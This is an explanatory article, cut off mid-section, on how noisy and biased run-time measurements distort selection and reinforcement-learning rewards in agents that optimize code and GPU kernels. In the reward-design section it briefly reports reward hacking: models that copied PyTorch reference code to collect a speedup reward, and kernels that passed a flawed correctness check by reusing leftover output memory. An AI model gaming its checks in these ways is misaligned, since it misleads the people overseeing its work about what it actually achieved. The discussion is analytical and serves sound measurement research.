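# Noisy timing rewards and selection for lucky measurements in agents that optimize program speed

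## How a program's run time becomes a reward

Code-optimizing agents are AI systems that rewrite programs to run faster while producing the same output. Most use a large language model to write new versions of a program, then rank the versions by measured run time. Some work on ordinary programs, such as solutions to programming-contest problems. Many work on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations, such as matrix multiplication, on graphics processors (GPUs). Large AI models spend most of their computing time in a few such kernels, so even small speedups save money.

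Suppose an engineer gives an agent a routine that takes 10.0 milliseconds and asks for a faster one. The agent writes 100 versions, a test program times each of them once, and the agent returns the version with the lowest time, 9.1 milliseconds. That version may really take 9% less time than the original. Or it may usually take 9.6 milliseconds but have been timed when the machine was less busy than usual. Timing 100 versions gives 100 chances for an error like this, and picking the lowest time favors versions that benefited from one.

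### From generated code to a speedup

A candidate is a version of the program that the agent submits for timing. The harness is the code and machines that run candidates, check their output and time them. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry from Baidu that strictly separates the harness from a controller. The harness compiles, checks, times and archives the candidates, and the controller uses the results to decide what the model should try next. Any error in the timings therefore directly affects the controller's choices.

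The harness first compiles each candidate, which can take tens of seconds for a kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language. It then runs the candidate on test inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted reference implementation. Speed matters only if the candidate is valid. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a candidate as invalid if it fails to compile, crashes or gives wrong output.

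The correctness check can be elaborate. AutoKernel, an open-source system (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), tests every kernel in five stages before measuring its speed. The stages are a quick run on a small input, a sweep over eight to ten input shapes in three number formats, inputs chosen to provoke numerical trouble, three runs that must give bit-for-bit identical output, and awkward sizes such as 1,023. Checks like these are easy to get subtly wrong. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, and found a flaw in its harness. The harness ran the reference implementation just before the candidate and let the candidate reuse the same output memory. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest of the right answer was already there. They fixed this by running the candidate first.

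Candidate 37 passes, so the harness times it, usually by running it many times and reducing the readings to one number. For their published results, Jaber and Jaber ran each configuration 200 times, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the readings and averaged the rest. The candidate's speedup is the baseline's run time divided by its own, so anything above 1 means the candidate is faster. If the baseline takes 10.0 milliseconds and candidate 37 takes 9.7, the speedup is 10.0 / 9.7, or about 1.03. This figure applies only to the input and machine used for the measurement. Baronio and colleagues caution that their own speedups are accurate only for the array sizes they tested, on their Nvidia H200 GPUs.

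### Picking a winner, keeping an incumbent, training a model

Systems use the 1.03 in different ways. The simplest is best-of-N selection, as in the opening example, which means generating N candidates, timing them all and keeping the fastest. Baronio and colleagues evaluated their trained model, Kevin, with 16 parallel attempts per task and eight successive revisions within each attempt, for a total of 128 kernels per task. When they took the fastest correct kernel for each task, the mean speedup over the standard PyTorch version was 1.10. When they instead averaged over the 16 attempts, scoring each by its fastest kernel or as zero if none worked, the mean was 0.40. Most of that gap surely comes from real differences between attempts, including failures. But the 1.10 is still based on the maximum of many measurements for each task, and N can be far larger than 128. Khan and colleagues cite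 TTT-Discover, a system that used 25,600 GPU evaluations to optimize a single kernel from a protein-structure model.

A search loop instead stores the best-scoring candidate so far, the incumbent, and asks the model to edit it. In AutoKernel, the model changes one file, and the harness checks the result and measures its throughput (work done per second). If the new throughput exceeds the stored best by more than 1%, the system stores the edited kernel and its score as the new incumbent. Otherwise it reverts the edit, and after five reverts in a row it moves on to another kernel. One round takes about 90 seconds, which Jaber and Jaber divide evenly among checking, timing and the model's work, and a ten-hour run completes 300 to 400 rounds.

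Even with accurate timings, a strict loop that keeps a single incumbent can discard useful candidates. *Kernel Forge* (2026) points out that a candidate that is slower now may become the basis of a faster one after further edits. Some systems use beam search, which carries several candidates forward, though they too may favour whatever looks fastest at the moment. In either case, the score decides which programs the next edits start from. A misleading time causes only one bad pick at the end of best-of-N selection, but in a loop it can also lead the search to build on a worse program and set a false record for later candidates to beat.

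The remaining use is to change the model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat. Its policy determines whether it switches the heater on at a given room temperature, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a code-writing model, the policy is the model, the action is the whole program it writes in response to a prompt, and the reward comes from the harness. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that programs with high rewards become more likely.

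A raw score of 1.33 means little unless we know what is normal for the task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics problems, estimates this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The original version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict the expected reward, and GRPO avoids that extra computation.

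Kevin's training shows run time entering this scheme directly. For each task the model writes 16 kernels in parallel. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scores zero. The researchers also give zero to kernels that call PyTorch's ready-made functions, because early models had copied the reference code and collected the reward for a speedup of 1. (That is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.)

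Baronio and colleagues print a sequence of attempts at a three-dimensional convolution that includes speedups of 1.06, 0.61, 1.19 and 1.93 and one kernel that failed to compile. If those five had formed a GRPO group, their scores would have been 1.36, 0.91, 1.49, 2.23 and 0, with an average of about 1.20. Training would push the model toward the kernel with the 1.06 speedup and away from the one with 0.61 only because of their run times, since both give correct answers.

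Other designs tie the reward less directly to run time. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, got their best results by ranking each generated program's times against those of human solutions to the same contest problem, and rewarding programs that placed high enough. The ranking still depends on measured run times. Under any of these designs, the programs generated during training don't need to be kept, so a timing error persists, if at all, as a small change in the model's weights.

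### A notation for timing errors

A measured run time combines the program's speed with two kinds of error. Noise is error that changes from run to run, for instance because another process briefly used the processor. Measurement bias is error that stays the same as long as the setup does, so averaging more runs in the same setup reduces noise but not bias. The setup is everything about a measurement except the program's own logic: the machine, where the program and its data sit in memory, the clock speed, other load, and the order of runs.

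Nelson Elhage's newsletter essay *Performance engineering requires stable benchmarks* (2020) draws a similar distinction. He imagines a change that would speed up a family of related programs by 5% on average but slow one of them by 3% by shifting unrelated data in memory. The slowdown would recur on every run, so re-running that program would never reveal the 5% average gain. Elhage classifies effects by origin, calling those from outside the program noise and those from inside it instability. The distinction used here depends on whether repeating the measurement helps, so the two classifications sometimes disagree. For example, if a hot room slows a processor all afternoon, the effect is noise in Elhage's terms, but here it is a bias in the measurements taken that afternoon.

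In symbols, for program *i* in setup *s*:

$$y_i = \mu_i + b_{i,s} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_i$ is the logarithm of the measured run time, $\mu_i$ the logarithm of the true run time, $b_{i,s}$ the measurement bias and $\varepsilon$ the noise. A program has no single run time, so "true" means the typical run time, averaged on the log scale, over the machines and conditions in which people will use the program. The test server's quirks therefore count as part of the true run time only if the program will never run anywhere else.

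The reward uses logarithms because speedups are ratios. If one program takes 25% longer than another, the other takes 20% less time than the first, so the size of the difference depends on which program is the reference. On a log scale, the difference is 0.223 either way and only the sign changes, as *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* (2021) explains in a general discussion of relative effects. Averaging also works better on a log scale. If a candidate measures twice as fast as the baseline once and half as fast the next time, its average speedup is 1.25, which suggests an improvement, but its average log speedup is zero.

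Small differences in natural logarithms are also easy to read because they are nearly percentages. Candidate 37, at 9.7 milliseconds against the baseline's 10.0, differs by 0.030 on the log scale, or about 3%. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), which uses logs to compare predicted with observed case counts, finds that a log difference stays close to the percentage difference even when the two numbers differ by a factor of two or three, if the percentage is relative to their average.

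Subtracting the candidate's equation from the baseline's gives the measured log speedup:

$$\log(\text{speedup}) = (\mu_0 - \mu_i) + (b_{0,s} - b_{i,s}) + (\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_i)$$

with 0 standing for the baseline. The first bracket is the real gain and the other two are error. A machine that runs everything 10% slowly adds the same amount to both biases, and the subtraction removes it. A memory layout that happens to suit candidate 37 and not the baseline stays in. So does the general slowness of the machine, if the harness timed the baseline last week on a different one. An unlucky baseline reading, meanwhile, inflates the speedups of all 100 candidates by the same factor. It leaves their ranking alone but can make a whole batch of useless edits look like improvements.

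### Why a clock is harder to use than a pass/fail test

Most reinforcement learning for code has used a simpler reward: whether the program passes its tests. Test suites have gaps, as the KernelBench bug shows, but a deterministic program that passes a test today will normally pass it tomorrow, while its run time will be different. Chambon and colleagues took their problems from an existing programming contest collection, whose original tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average. With tests that short, a disturbance of a few tens of milliseconds can outweigh the difference in speed between two correct solutions. They note that an earlier project measured a 1.91x speedup between identical programs.

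Timing noise matters more when the gains being measured are small. The contest entry by Shui and colleagues reached speedups of 18.05 and 29.68 on two of its five tasks, which no ordinary timing error could produce, but on another task the speedup was 1.12. AutoKernel's instructions to its model list typical gains of 10 to 50% for tuning block sizes (how much data the kernel handles at a time) but only 5 to 15% for changes to the arithmetic. Gains in mature software are smaller still. Elhage recalls that the database SQLite became 50% faster through a long series of improvements of under 1% each, and argues that changes of 1 or 2% are worth having because they add up. He also reports that benchmarks of the Ruby systems he worked on at the payments company Stripe commonly varied by 5 to 10%.

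Small timing differences still matter when the total speedup is large. Once a search has found a kernel 18 times faster than the baseline, it next compares that kernel with a slightly edited copy. The two may differ in speed by 2%, so the harness has to measure run time precisely enough to detect that difference.

This leaves open how large $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are on the machines that agents use, and how far careful measurement can shrink them. It also leaves open how the remaining error affects selection when a system picks the lowest of 100 readings, tests several hundred edits a night against its current best program, or adjusts a model's weights toward the programs that seemed fast.

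## Why the same program gives different times

Even a trivial program takes a different time on each run. In February 2026 a programmer who blogs at twigslot timed 100 identical passes of a loop that adds up a 4-megabyte array, on a desktop computer with a 16-core AMD processor. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 9.29%, and the slowest pass took 43% longer than the fastest. Timing each program once on this machine could not have shown whether candidate 37, with its apparent gain of 3%, was faster than its baseline.

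### Interruptions, caches and clocks

Some of that spread comes from the operating system, which shares the processor's cores among many programs. It often pauses one program to run another or to handle an interrupt (a signal from a device such as a network card). The paused program loses that time, and usually a little more because the other work has overwritten some of its data in the core's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. The operating system may also resume the program on a different core, whose own caches hold none of its data. When the blogger tied the loop to a single core, the coefficient of variation fell to 1.30%. With two more fixes, it was 2.14% on one attempt and 1.11% on the next, so these estimates of spread are rough.

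The timing code can cause interruptions too. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026), a study of clock control on small embedded computers, describes false stalls of 46 to 51 milliseconds caused by a Linux safety limit, which by default suspends a high-priority program once it has run for 950 milliseconds of any second. Another false stall, of 4.8 milliseconds, recurred at regular intervals because the harness sometimes wrote out its log during the timed part.

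Caches also let one measurement affect the next. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) timed matrix multiplication on a GPU for many matrix sizes, in order of size. Within each series of 1,024 measurements, the time to read one of the matrices drifted by 43%, which the study attributes to caches and address-translation tables filling up. Because the sizes were timed in order, this drift looked like an effect of size. If a harness always times the baseline first, an effect of order could similarly look like a difference in speed between the programs.

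Processors also change their clock speed, slowing down to save power or avoid overheating and speeding up when they have power and cooling to spare. In *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*, Nvidia engineers Fiser and Jodłowski measured how long a CPU took to launch an empty GPU kernel. The average was 2.70 microseconds, with a coefficient of variation of 16%. The coefficient fell to 3% when they set the operating system to favour performance and switched off turbo boost, which temporarily raises the clock above its normal maximum. Keeping the program and its memory on the processor nearest the GPU brought it down to 1%.

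Their GPU behaved similarly. A matrix-multiplication kernel averaged 4.27 milliseconds with a spread of 3.67%. As the chip warmed from 66 to 76 °C, its clock fell from 1,575 to 1,410 MHz, then jumped to 1,965 MHz near the end of the run. Locking the clock at 1,215 MHz cut the spread to 0.39% but slowed the kernel to 5.05 milliseconds.

Locking the clock makes times repeatable, but at a clock speed that users may never run at. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that the default clock lock in Nvidia's profiler made some kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower than at production clocks. A slower core also spends fewer of its cycles waiting for memory, so the lock could change which of two candidates is faster if one is limited by arithmetic and the other by memory.

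*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports that GPU clocks, when not locked, typically vary by 5 to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. An optimized program that does less arithmetic also draws less power, so it may run at a higher clock speed and measure faster than its code alone would explain. The paper treats this as an error and locks the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain under heavy load. But if users' GPUs also run with unlocked clocks, users get some of that extra speed too.

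### Programs that compile while they run

Java, JavaScript and several other languages usually use just-in-time (JIT) compilation. The program starts out interpreted, and the runtime compiles the most heavily used parts into machine code as the program runs. Early runs are therefore slow, so people usually discard the first few and assume that the rest show the program's steady, best speed.

Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, tested that assumption under far stricter conditions than most harnesses provide. They ran each of six small, well-known benchmark programs 2,000 times in a row inside a single process. They repeated this in 30 fresh processes, rebooting the machine before each and waiting for it to return to the same temperature. They then used a statistical method to look for lasting shifts in the run times. Depending on the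 machine, only 30.0 to 43.5% of the combinations of language system and benchmark consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. Others got slower, never settled, or behaved differently from one process to the next. Compilation and garbage collection (the automatic recovery of unused memory) explained only some of this.

The same program can take different times in different processes partly because the compiler works in the background. The computer scientist Stefan Marr explains that in each process, the compiler may have collected slightly different information about the program by the time it compiles a given part, so it may optimize that part differently. More runs in the same process mostly time the same compiled code again, while a new process can produce different code.

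### Other users of the same machine

An agent spends most of its time waiting for its language model, so giving each agent its own GPU is wasteful. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) profiled one kernel-writing agent and found that it kept its GPU busy for only 3.4% of the session. But sharing a GPU distorts timings. When they ran eight benchmarking commands on each GPU without protection, measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when commands ran alone.

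Sharing GPUs can change which candidate looks fastest because it doesn't slow every candidate by the same factor. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds alone and its second-best took 50.3. When 64 agents shared the GPUs, the best kernel measured 53.9 and the second-best 49.3, so the agent would have kept the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among that agent's leading candidates, while a second run without sharing reproduced the original order. Feng and colleagues warn that repeating the measurement under the same load does not recover the true times. Their system lets commands share a GPU for compiling and checking, but pauses the others while one command is timing a kernel.

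A single unrelated job on the same GPU can distort a program's measured time. When Korolev (2026) compared GPU programs written in three languages for *What Irregularity Costs*, such a job made a 0.044-millisecond kernel measure 4.455 milliseconds. He notes that the wrong figure looked plausible. His harness now will not start if another process holds much of the GPU's memory.

### Timing work on a GPU

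GPU programs are harder to time because the CPU only queues kernels and then carries on with other work. Reading the CPU clock just before and just after the launch would mostly measure the launch, according to a GPU timing guide from the speech-recognition company Speechmatics. The harness has to synchronize, meaning wait for the GPU to finish, before it reads the clock the second time.

Waiting for the result also adds to the measured time. Korolev found that the CPU thread checks briefly for the result and then goes to sleep, and that waking it takes about 130 microseconds. This delay affected his three languages unevenly and made one sometimes appear to take four times as long, although its kernel's running time was steady. He now launches several kernels in each timed window and divides the total time by their number.

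Another method is to put markers called events into the GPU's queue before and after the kernel, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. The documentation for FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, recommends this where launch overhead is negligible compared with the kernel's run time. With very short kernels, the GPU may finish one before the CPU has submitted the next, and the measured time can include that idle gap. It can also include other work. Fiser and Jodłowski show that with four queues running at once, events around a 5-millisecond kernel can give a time anywhere from 5 to 20 milliseconds.

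A CUDA graph avoids most of the launch overhead by recording a series of launches and submitting them together. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes a test suite for kernel-writing agents that uses this method. After ten warm-up runs, the harness records a graph with enough copies of the kernel to last about a millisecond, replays it 100 times and averages the results. If it cannot record the graph, it times the kernel with events instead. AMD advises treating a speedup as suspect if the harness timed the baseline with one method and the candidate with the other.

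Kernels vary a lot in how much warm-up they need. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* reports that times on Nvidia's B200 GPU were still falling after 50 warm-up calls and had stabilized by 500, so a fixed ten calls would have been too few. *KernelFoundry* (2026) first estimates how long the kernel takes and then sets the warm-up by total time, so fast kernels get more warm-up runs than slow ones.

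The harness also has to control what is in the L2 cache, a large cache shared by the whole GPU, when timing starts. Running a kernel repeatedly on the same input can leave that input in the cache, whereas in real use other kernels may have overwritten it. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Benchmarking Guidelines* clears the L2 cache between samples and discards measurements taken while the GPU was slowing down to cool off.

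*SANTA++* (Lee, Pratt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cache can affect measured times. It compares a new kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, with a standard one. When 512 MiB of memory was overwritten before each timing, the standard kernel took 103.2 microseconds and the new one took 55.3, a speedup of 1.87. With only 4 MiB overwritten, the times were 92.4 and 53.3, a speedup of 1.73. Which figure is more useful depends on what runs before the kernel in practice.

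### Skewed, clustered and drifting errors

Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, found that timing errors in four small Julia programs did not behave like independent draws from a bell curve, which makes textbook statistics harder to apply. They ran many trials of each program, with 10,000 timings per trial, and took the mean of each trial. If the timings were independent, these means should be nearly identical. The means for one program were skewed, with outliers, and the means for two others fell into two separate groups. The means drifted upward for one of those two and for the fourth program.

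Times are skewed because an interruption can add a lot of time and no event removes as much. Two peaks suggest that the program or machine settles into one of two states for a whole trial, which can depend on where the program's data sits in memory. Drift often comes from temperature. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (Melis, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that makes room temperature rise and fall, which changes how hard it is to keep the processor cool.

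Lee and colleagues timed two kernels on a laptop with an RTX 5090 GPU and unlocked clocks. They made 60 timing runs of five rounds each, and timed both kernels 100 times per round. In all 60 runs, times drifted by more than 5% between the first and second halves, and the medians of the rounds varied by more than 10%. Their harness alternated between the kernels, so the drift was much the same for both. Over whole experiments, calendar time also ran ahead of the timer by about 2.0 to 2.35%.

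Drift matters because it weakens the usual benefit of repetition. For *n* independent runs with standard deviation σ, the standard error of their mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean of an unlimited number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.5%.

When a slow run tends to follow another slow run, each new reading adds less information. The formula still works if the effective sample size replaces *n*:

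$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between runs *k* places apart. *Random matrix product state models of gravitationally prepared states* (2025) uses the same correction for simulated physics data. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring runs, 0.64 between runs two apart, and keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.8. The correlations sum to 4, the denominator is 9, and the 100 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. The standard error is then 1.5%, three times what the simple formula gives. A harness using the simple formula would wrongly count many differences of 1 or 2% as real improvements.

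*MPI Benchmarking Revisited* (2015) found significant correlation of this kind in timings of messages between computers, and mentions keeping only a subset of the readings as one remedy. *Temporal Persistence for Stylized Rendering* (2026) times at least 300 frames in each of five processes, but treats each process rather than each frame as one observation, so its sample size is five. Errors close together in time are not always related, however. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), the harness submitted candidates and incumbents in pairs to try to cancel out shared disturbances. Across 1,354 pairs, the correlation between their errors was −0.001, but the two jobs in a pair had often run at different times.

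The worst case is an error that lasts for the whole session, because averaging the 100 runs does not reduce it. One of Korolev's kernels took 0.047 milliseconds in one pass through his benchmarks and 0.060 in each of three later passes. The problem was not visible in the spread of times within the first pass. An error like this biases all the measurements in a pass, but repeating the whole pass turns it into noise that averaging can reduce.

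### Minimum, median or mean

After a series of runs, the harness has to reduce the readings to one number. Chen and Revels argue for the minimum. In their model a program has a shortest possible run time $t_0$ on a given machine, and everything else that happens can only delay it:

$$t = t_0 + \sum_j X_j \tau_j$$

where $\tau_j$ is the length of one kind of delay and $X_j$ is the number of times it occurs. If the harness executes the program *n* times between two readings of the clock and divides the total time *T* by *n*, it gets

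$$\frac{T}{n} = t_0 + \frac{\text{total delay} + e}{n}$$

with *e* for the timer's own error. That error has a limited size, so it becomes negligible as *n* grows. But the total delay may grow in proportion to *n*, in which case dividing by *n* leaves it in place. The average then stays too high however many executions it includes. If delays are the only errors, the lowest reading is always the one closest to $t_0$.

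This leaves *n* only to overcome the timer's error. Chen and Revels give an example of a timer that can register intervals as short as about 1 nanosecond but may be wrong by about 1,000 nanoseconds. Their procedure times one execution, then two in a row, and so on up to 1,000, and divides each time by the number of executions. The lowest result is a rough estimate of the run time, which they use to look up *n* in a table. A program that takes longer than 1,000 nanoseconds needs only one execution per measurement, and the shortest programs need up to 1,000. More than 1,000 would not help, because the timer's error per execution would already be too small for the timer to register. They built the table by timing many programs and finding where the minimum stopped falling, which was at about 250 executions for one program.

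In Chen and Revels's tests of a program that sums parts of an array, the mean and median jumped between two values from trial to trial, while the minimum stayed near one value. *Fewer Parameters, Longer Runtimes* (2026) similarly found that a few scheduling delays shifted timings of 0.5 to 4.1 milliseconds by 10 to 30% but hardly changed the minimum. The developers of Julia use Chen and Revels's method on more than 1,300 benchmarks, where it has caught dozens of serious slowdowns, defined as increases of at least 30% in the minimum. This record is therefore little evidence of how well the method detects edits that change run time by 1 or 2%.

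Melis objects that the method assumes disturbances are sparse and memoryless, meaning that some runs escape them entirely and earlier runs do not affect later ones. A hot chip breaks both assumptions, and a GPU that is busy throughout the session breaks the first. In either case, even the fastest reading includes a delay, which may be larger for one candidate than for another.

Clock boosts are another problem because they make programs faster. Chen and Revels acknowledge this in a footnote and assume that users set their machines to run at full performance. On Fiser and Jodłowski's unlocked GPU, the lowest reading would probably have come from the short stretch at 1,965 MHz. The measurements in *KREX* also don't fit a model with only delays, because the rival kernel took 50.3 microseconds alone and 49.3 on a shared GPU.

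The minimum is also noisy. Across ten repetitions of the twigslot experiment, the minimum of 100 passes had a coefficient of variation of 2.24% with no precautions and 2.45% with all three of the blogger's fixes. With that much spread, comparing one minimum from each program would pick the slower program about a quarter of the time when the real difference is 2%. The blogger nevertheless concludes that the minimum can reliably reveal improvements of 1 or 2%. Minimums also fall with more readings, so a candidate timed 200 times has an advantage over a baseline timed 20 times.

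The median is a common compromise. It ignores occasional delays without depending on a single lucky reading, but it can jump when the times cluster around two values. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for models that optimize code in existing projects, uses the median to limit the influence of outliers. The mean is the most sensitive to outliers, which is sometimes an advantage. Suppose a candidate usually takes 9.5 milliseconds but uses so much memory that one run in ten includes an extra 10-millisecond pause for garbage collection. Its minimum and median are both 9.5, which beats a steady baseline of 10.0, but its mean is 10.5, the average time users would experience over many runs.

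### Why short programs suffer most

The size of many disturbances does not depend on the program. Suppose interruptions of 50 microseconds arrive at random, 100 times a second on average. A one-second program is interrupted about 100 times, give or take 10, so the standard deviation of its run time is about 0.05% of the mean. A 10-millisecond program is interrupted once on average, and the figure is about 0.5%. A 0.1-millisecond kernel is usually not interrupted, but about one run in a hundred takes 50% longer, and the figure is about 5%. Making the program 100 times shorter makes the relative spread ten times larger. Timer error and launch overhead also take up a larger share of a short measurement.

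Even with the protections in *KREX*, timing errors were larger for shorter kernels. For kernels that ran for more than 10 milliseconds, 95% of measured times were at most 0.30% too high. The limit was 1.58% for kernels over 1 millisecond and 3.90% for those over 0.1 milliseconds.

One remedy is to give the program more work. *How to benchmark* (2026) recommends making the run long enough that start-up and other overhead take only a small fraction of the total time. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* similarly enlarged the benchmark's inputs, which raised the time for one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. But a larger input can change which program is fastest, because the data may no longer fit in the cache. Repeating the short task many times in one timed window keeps the input the same size, but the harness must then clear the cache between repetitions if real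 use would start with a cold cache.

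## Timing errors that repeat with the setup

Averaging does not remove measurement bias, so a narrow confidence interval can surround a wrong answer. Suppose a candidate does exactly the same work as its baseline, but its position in memory happens to reduce its run time by 2%. Single runs of either program have a standard deviation of 1%. After 100 runs of each, the harness would typically report a gain of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 2.3%. After 10,000 runs of each, the interval would be 1.97 to 2.03%. The candidate is no faster than the baseline when averaged over all the positions it could occupy, but the extra runs narrow the interval around 2% without moving it toward zero.

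In the earlier notation, the width of the interval depends only on $\varepsilon$, while the biases $b_{i,s}$ shift its center.

### Unused settings and the order of files

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed how large these errors can be on ordinary computers. They first timed a tiny C program whose loop adds 1 to each of three variables, 65,536 times. Between measurements they changed only the total size of the environment variables, the text settings (such as the path of the user's home folder) that Unix systems pass to every program. The loop doesn't use these settings, but its run time on a workstation with an Intel Core 2 processor often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

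They then tested whether programs run faster when the gcc compiler uses its O3 optimizations instead of the milder O2. They took 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, and ran each 5,940 times on lightly loaded machines. For perlbench, which is based on the Perl language interpreter, they tried the default link order, an alphabetical one and 31 random ones. The link order is the order in which the build combines the program's compiled files into one executable. Depending on the link order, the speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. A later passage in the same paper gives a slightly narrower range, from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. A researcher who used a single link order could have reported that O3 helps or that it hurts, with five consistent runs of each version as evidence.

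Changing the environment size moved the speedup between 0.91 and 1.07 for perlbench and between 0.88 and 1.09 for lbm, a fluid simulation. Most programs were less sensitive. For the median program on the Core 2, the gap between the best and worst speedup was 0.02 across link orders and 0.01 across environment sizes. On an older Pentium 4, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.04. Mytkowicz and colleagues also found the effect on a simulated processor, where the speedup of the compression program bzip2 ranged from 0.8 to 1.1. They expected Intel's compiler to avoid the problem, since Intel knows what code runs well on its processors, but the link order could still reverse the conclusion for 10 of the 12 programs.

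They also surveyed 133 papers from four leading conferences on compilers and computer architecture. Of these, 88 had a section on experiments, and none of the 88 dealt adequately with measurement bias. The median speedup these papers reported was 10%, which is within the range that link order alone produced for perlbench. Most of the papers used several benchmark programs, but averaging over programs does not necessarily cancel the bias. When Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged the O3 speedup over all 12 of their programs in each of 66 setups, the average still varied by 7% from setup to setup.

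### How alignment changes run time

The environment size matters because the operating system copies the environment variables into a program's memory at startup, next to the call stack. The call stack holds the local variables of running functions. If the environment grows by 100 bytes, the stack starts about 100 bytes further along, so the local variables' addresses all change, although their order stays the same.

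Memory addresses can affect a processor's speed in several ways. Processors move data between memory and caches in fixed blocks called cache lines, often of 64 bytes, so a value that fit in one line may straddle two after its address changes. Processors also let a read go ahead of an earlier write if a quick comparison of their addresses rules out an overlap. For some addresses, the comparison wrongly indicates an overlap, and the read has to wait.

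Mytkowicz and colleagues found signs of these false alarms in perlbench. They compared 340 of the Core 2's built-in event counts between the environment sizes at which the program ran fastest and slowest. Of these counts, 42 differed by more than 25%, and the count of blocked reads rose tenfold. They call this only a probable cause, because they could not identify the blocked reads on that processor.

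Link order similarly affects the addresses of the program's instructions. The linker places the compiled files one after another, so a new order moves most functions. A short loop that fits in one cache line in one order may cross into a second line in another. In the simulator, this determined how fast bzip2 ran. When its busiest loop fitted in a single line, the simulated processor held the loop in its instruction queue and stopped fetching it from the cache. The Core 2 has a similar feature, but the researchers could not confirm that it caused the differences on the real machine, because Intel had not published the feature's full rules and provided no way to monitor it or switch it off.

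The bias is still hard to predict. A larger environment sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the best link order for perlbench on the Pentium 4 was not the best on the Core 2.

Some Linux systems start the stack at a random address for security. Mytkowicz and colleagues turned this off to make their experiments repeatable. When randomization is on, each new process gets a different stack position, so much of the environment-size effect becomes noise that averaging over processes can reduce. If a harness disables randomization to get steadier times, that part of the effect becomes a bias that repeats across runs with the same setup.

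### Varying the setup, or testing the explanation

The first remedy that Mytkowicz and colleagues propose is setup randomization, which means measuring both programs in many different setups and comparing the two sets of results. Suppose a harness uses *K* independently chosen setups and runs each program *M* times in each. If single runs have standard deviation σ, and the difference between the two programs' biases has standard deviation τ across setups, the standard error of the average difference is

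$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{KM}}$$

Raising *M* shrinks only the second term. With τ at 2% and σ at 1%, 400 runs of each program in one setup leave a standard error of 2.0%. Dividing the same 400 runs among 20 setups reduces it to 0.45%, and using a new setup for every run reduces it to 0.12%. New setups take time to build, but where layout effects are larger than noise, they reduce the error far more than extra runs do.

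For perlbench, Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each version three times in each of 484 setups, which combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes. They estimated the speedup from O3 at 1.007, plus or minus 0.003. This margin is probably too small, because the 484 setups sample only 22 link orders. If the effect of link order had a standard deviation of about 4%, which would fit the range they found earlier, 22 link orders would leave a standard error of about 0.9%, more than the measured gain of 0.7%. They do acknowledge another limit, that the method removes bias only from the factors the experimenter varies.

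Their second remedy, causal analysis, tests an explanation for a result. The experimenter changes the supposed cause while disturbing as little else as possible, measures again, and checks whether the result changes as it should if the explanation is right. To test whether environment size affected the O3 speedup by moving the stack, the researchers fixed the stack's starting address and varied the environment size again. The speedup stopped changing for every program except perlbench. They found that perlbench copies its environment into the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, which shifts the data there too. When they also fixed the heap's starting address, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

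Causal analysis can test the explanation for a candidate's speed gain. If the candidate supposedly runs faster because it avoids a repeated calculation, an engineer could put the calculation back, keep the layout as similar as possible, and see whether the gain disappears. This requires a specific explanation for the gain and some care, so it suits a few important candidates better than the hundreds that a search produces overnight.

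### Stabilizer

Changing the link order varies layout only crudely, because it moves whole files. An edit that lengthens one function still shifts every function after it in the same file. In *STABILIZER* (2013), Curtsinger and Berger presented a finer method. They point out that a compiled program is one sample from the set of possible layouts, however many times one runs it. Their tool, Stabilizer, changes the layout repeatedly while the program runs.

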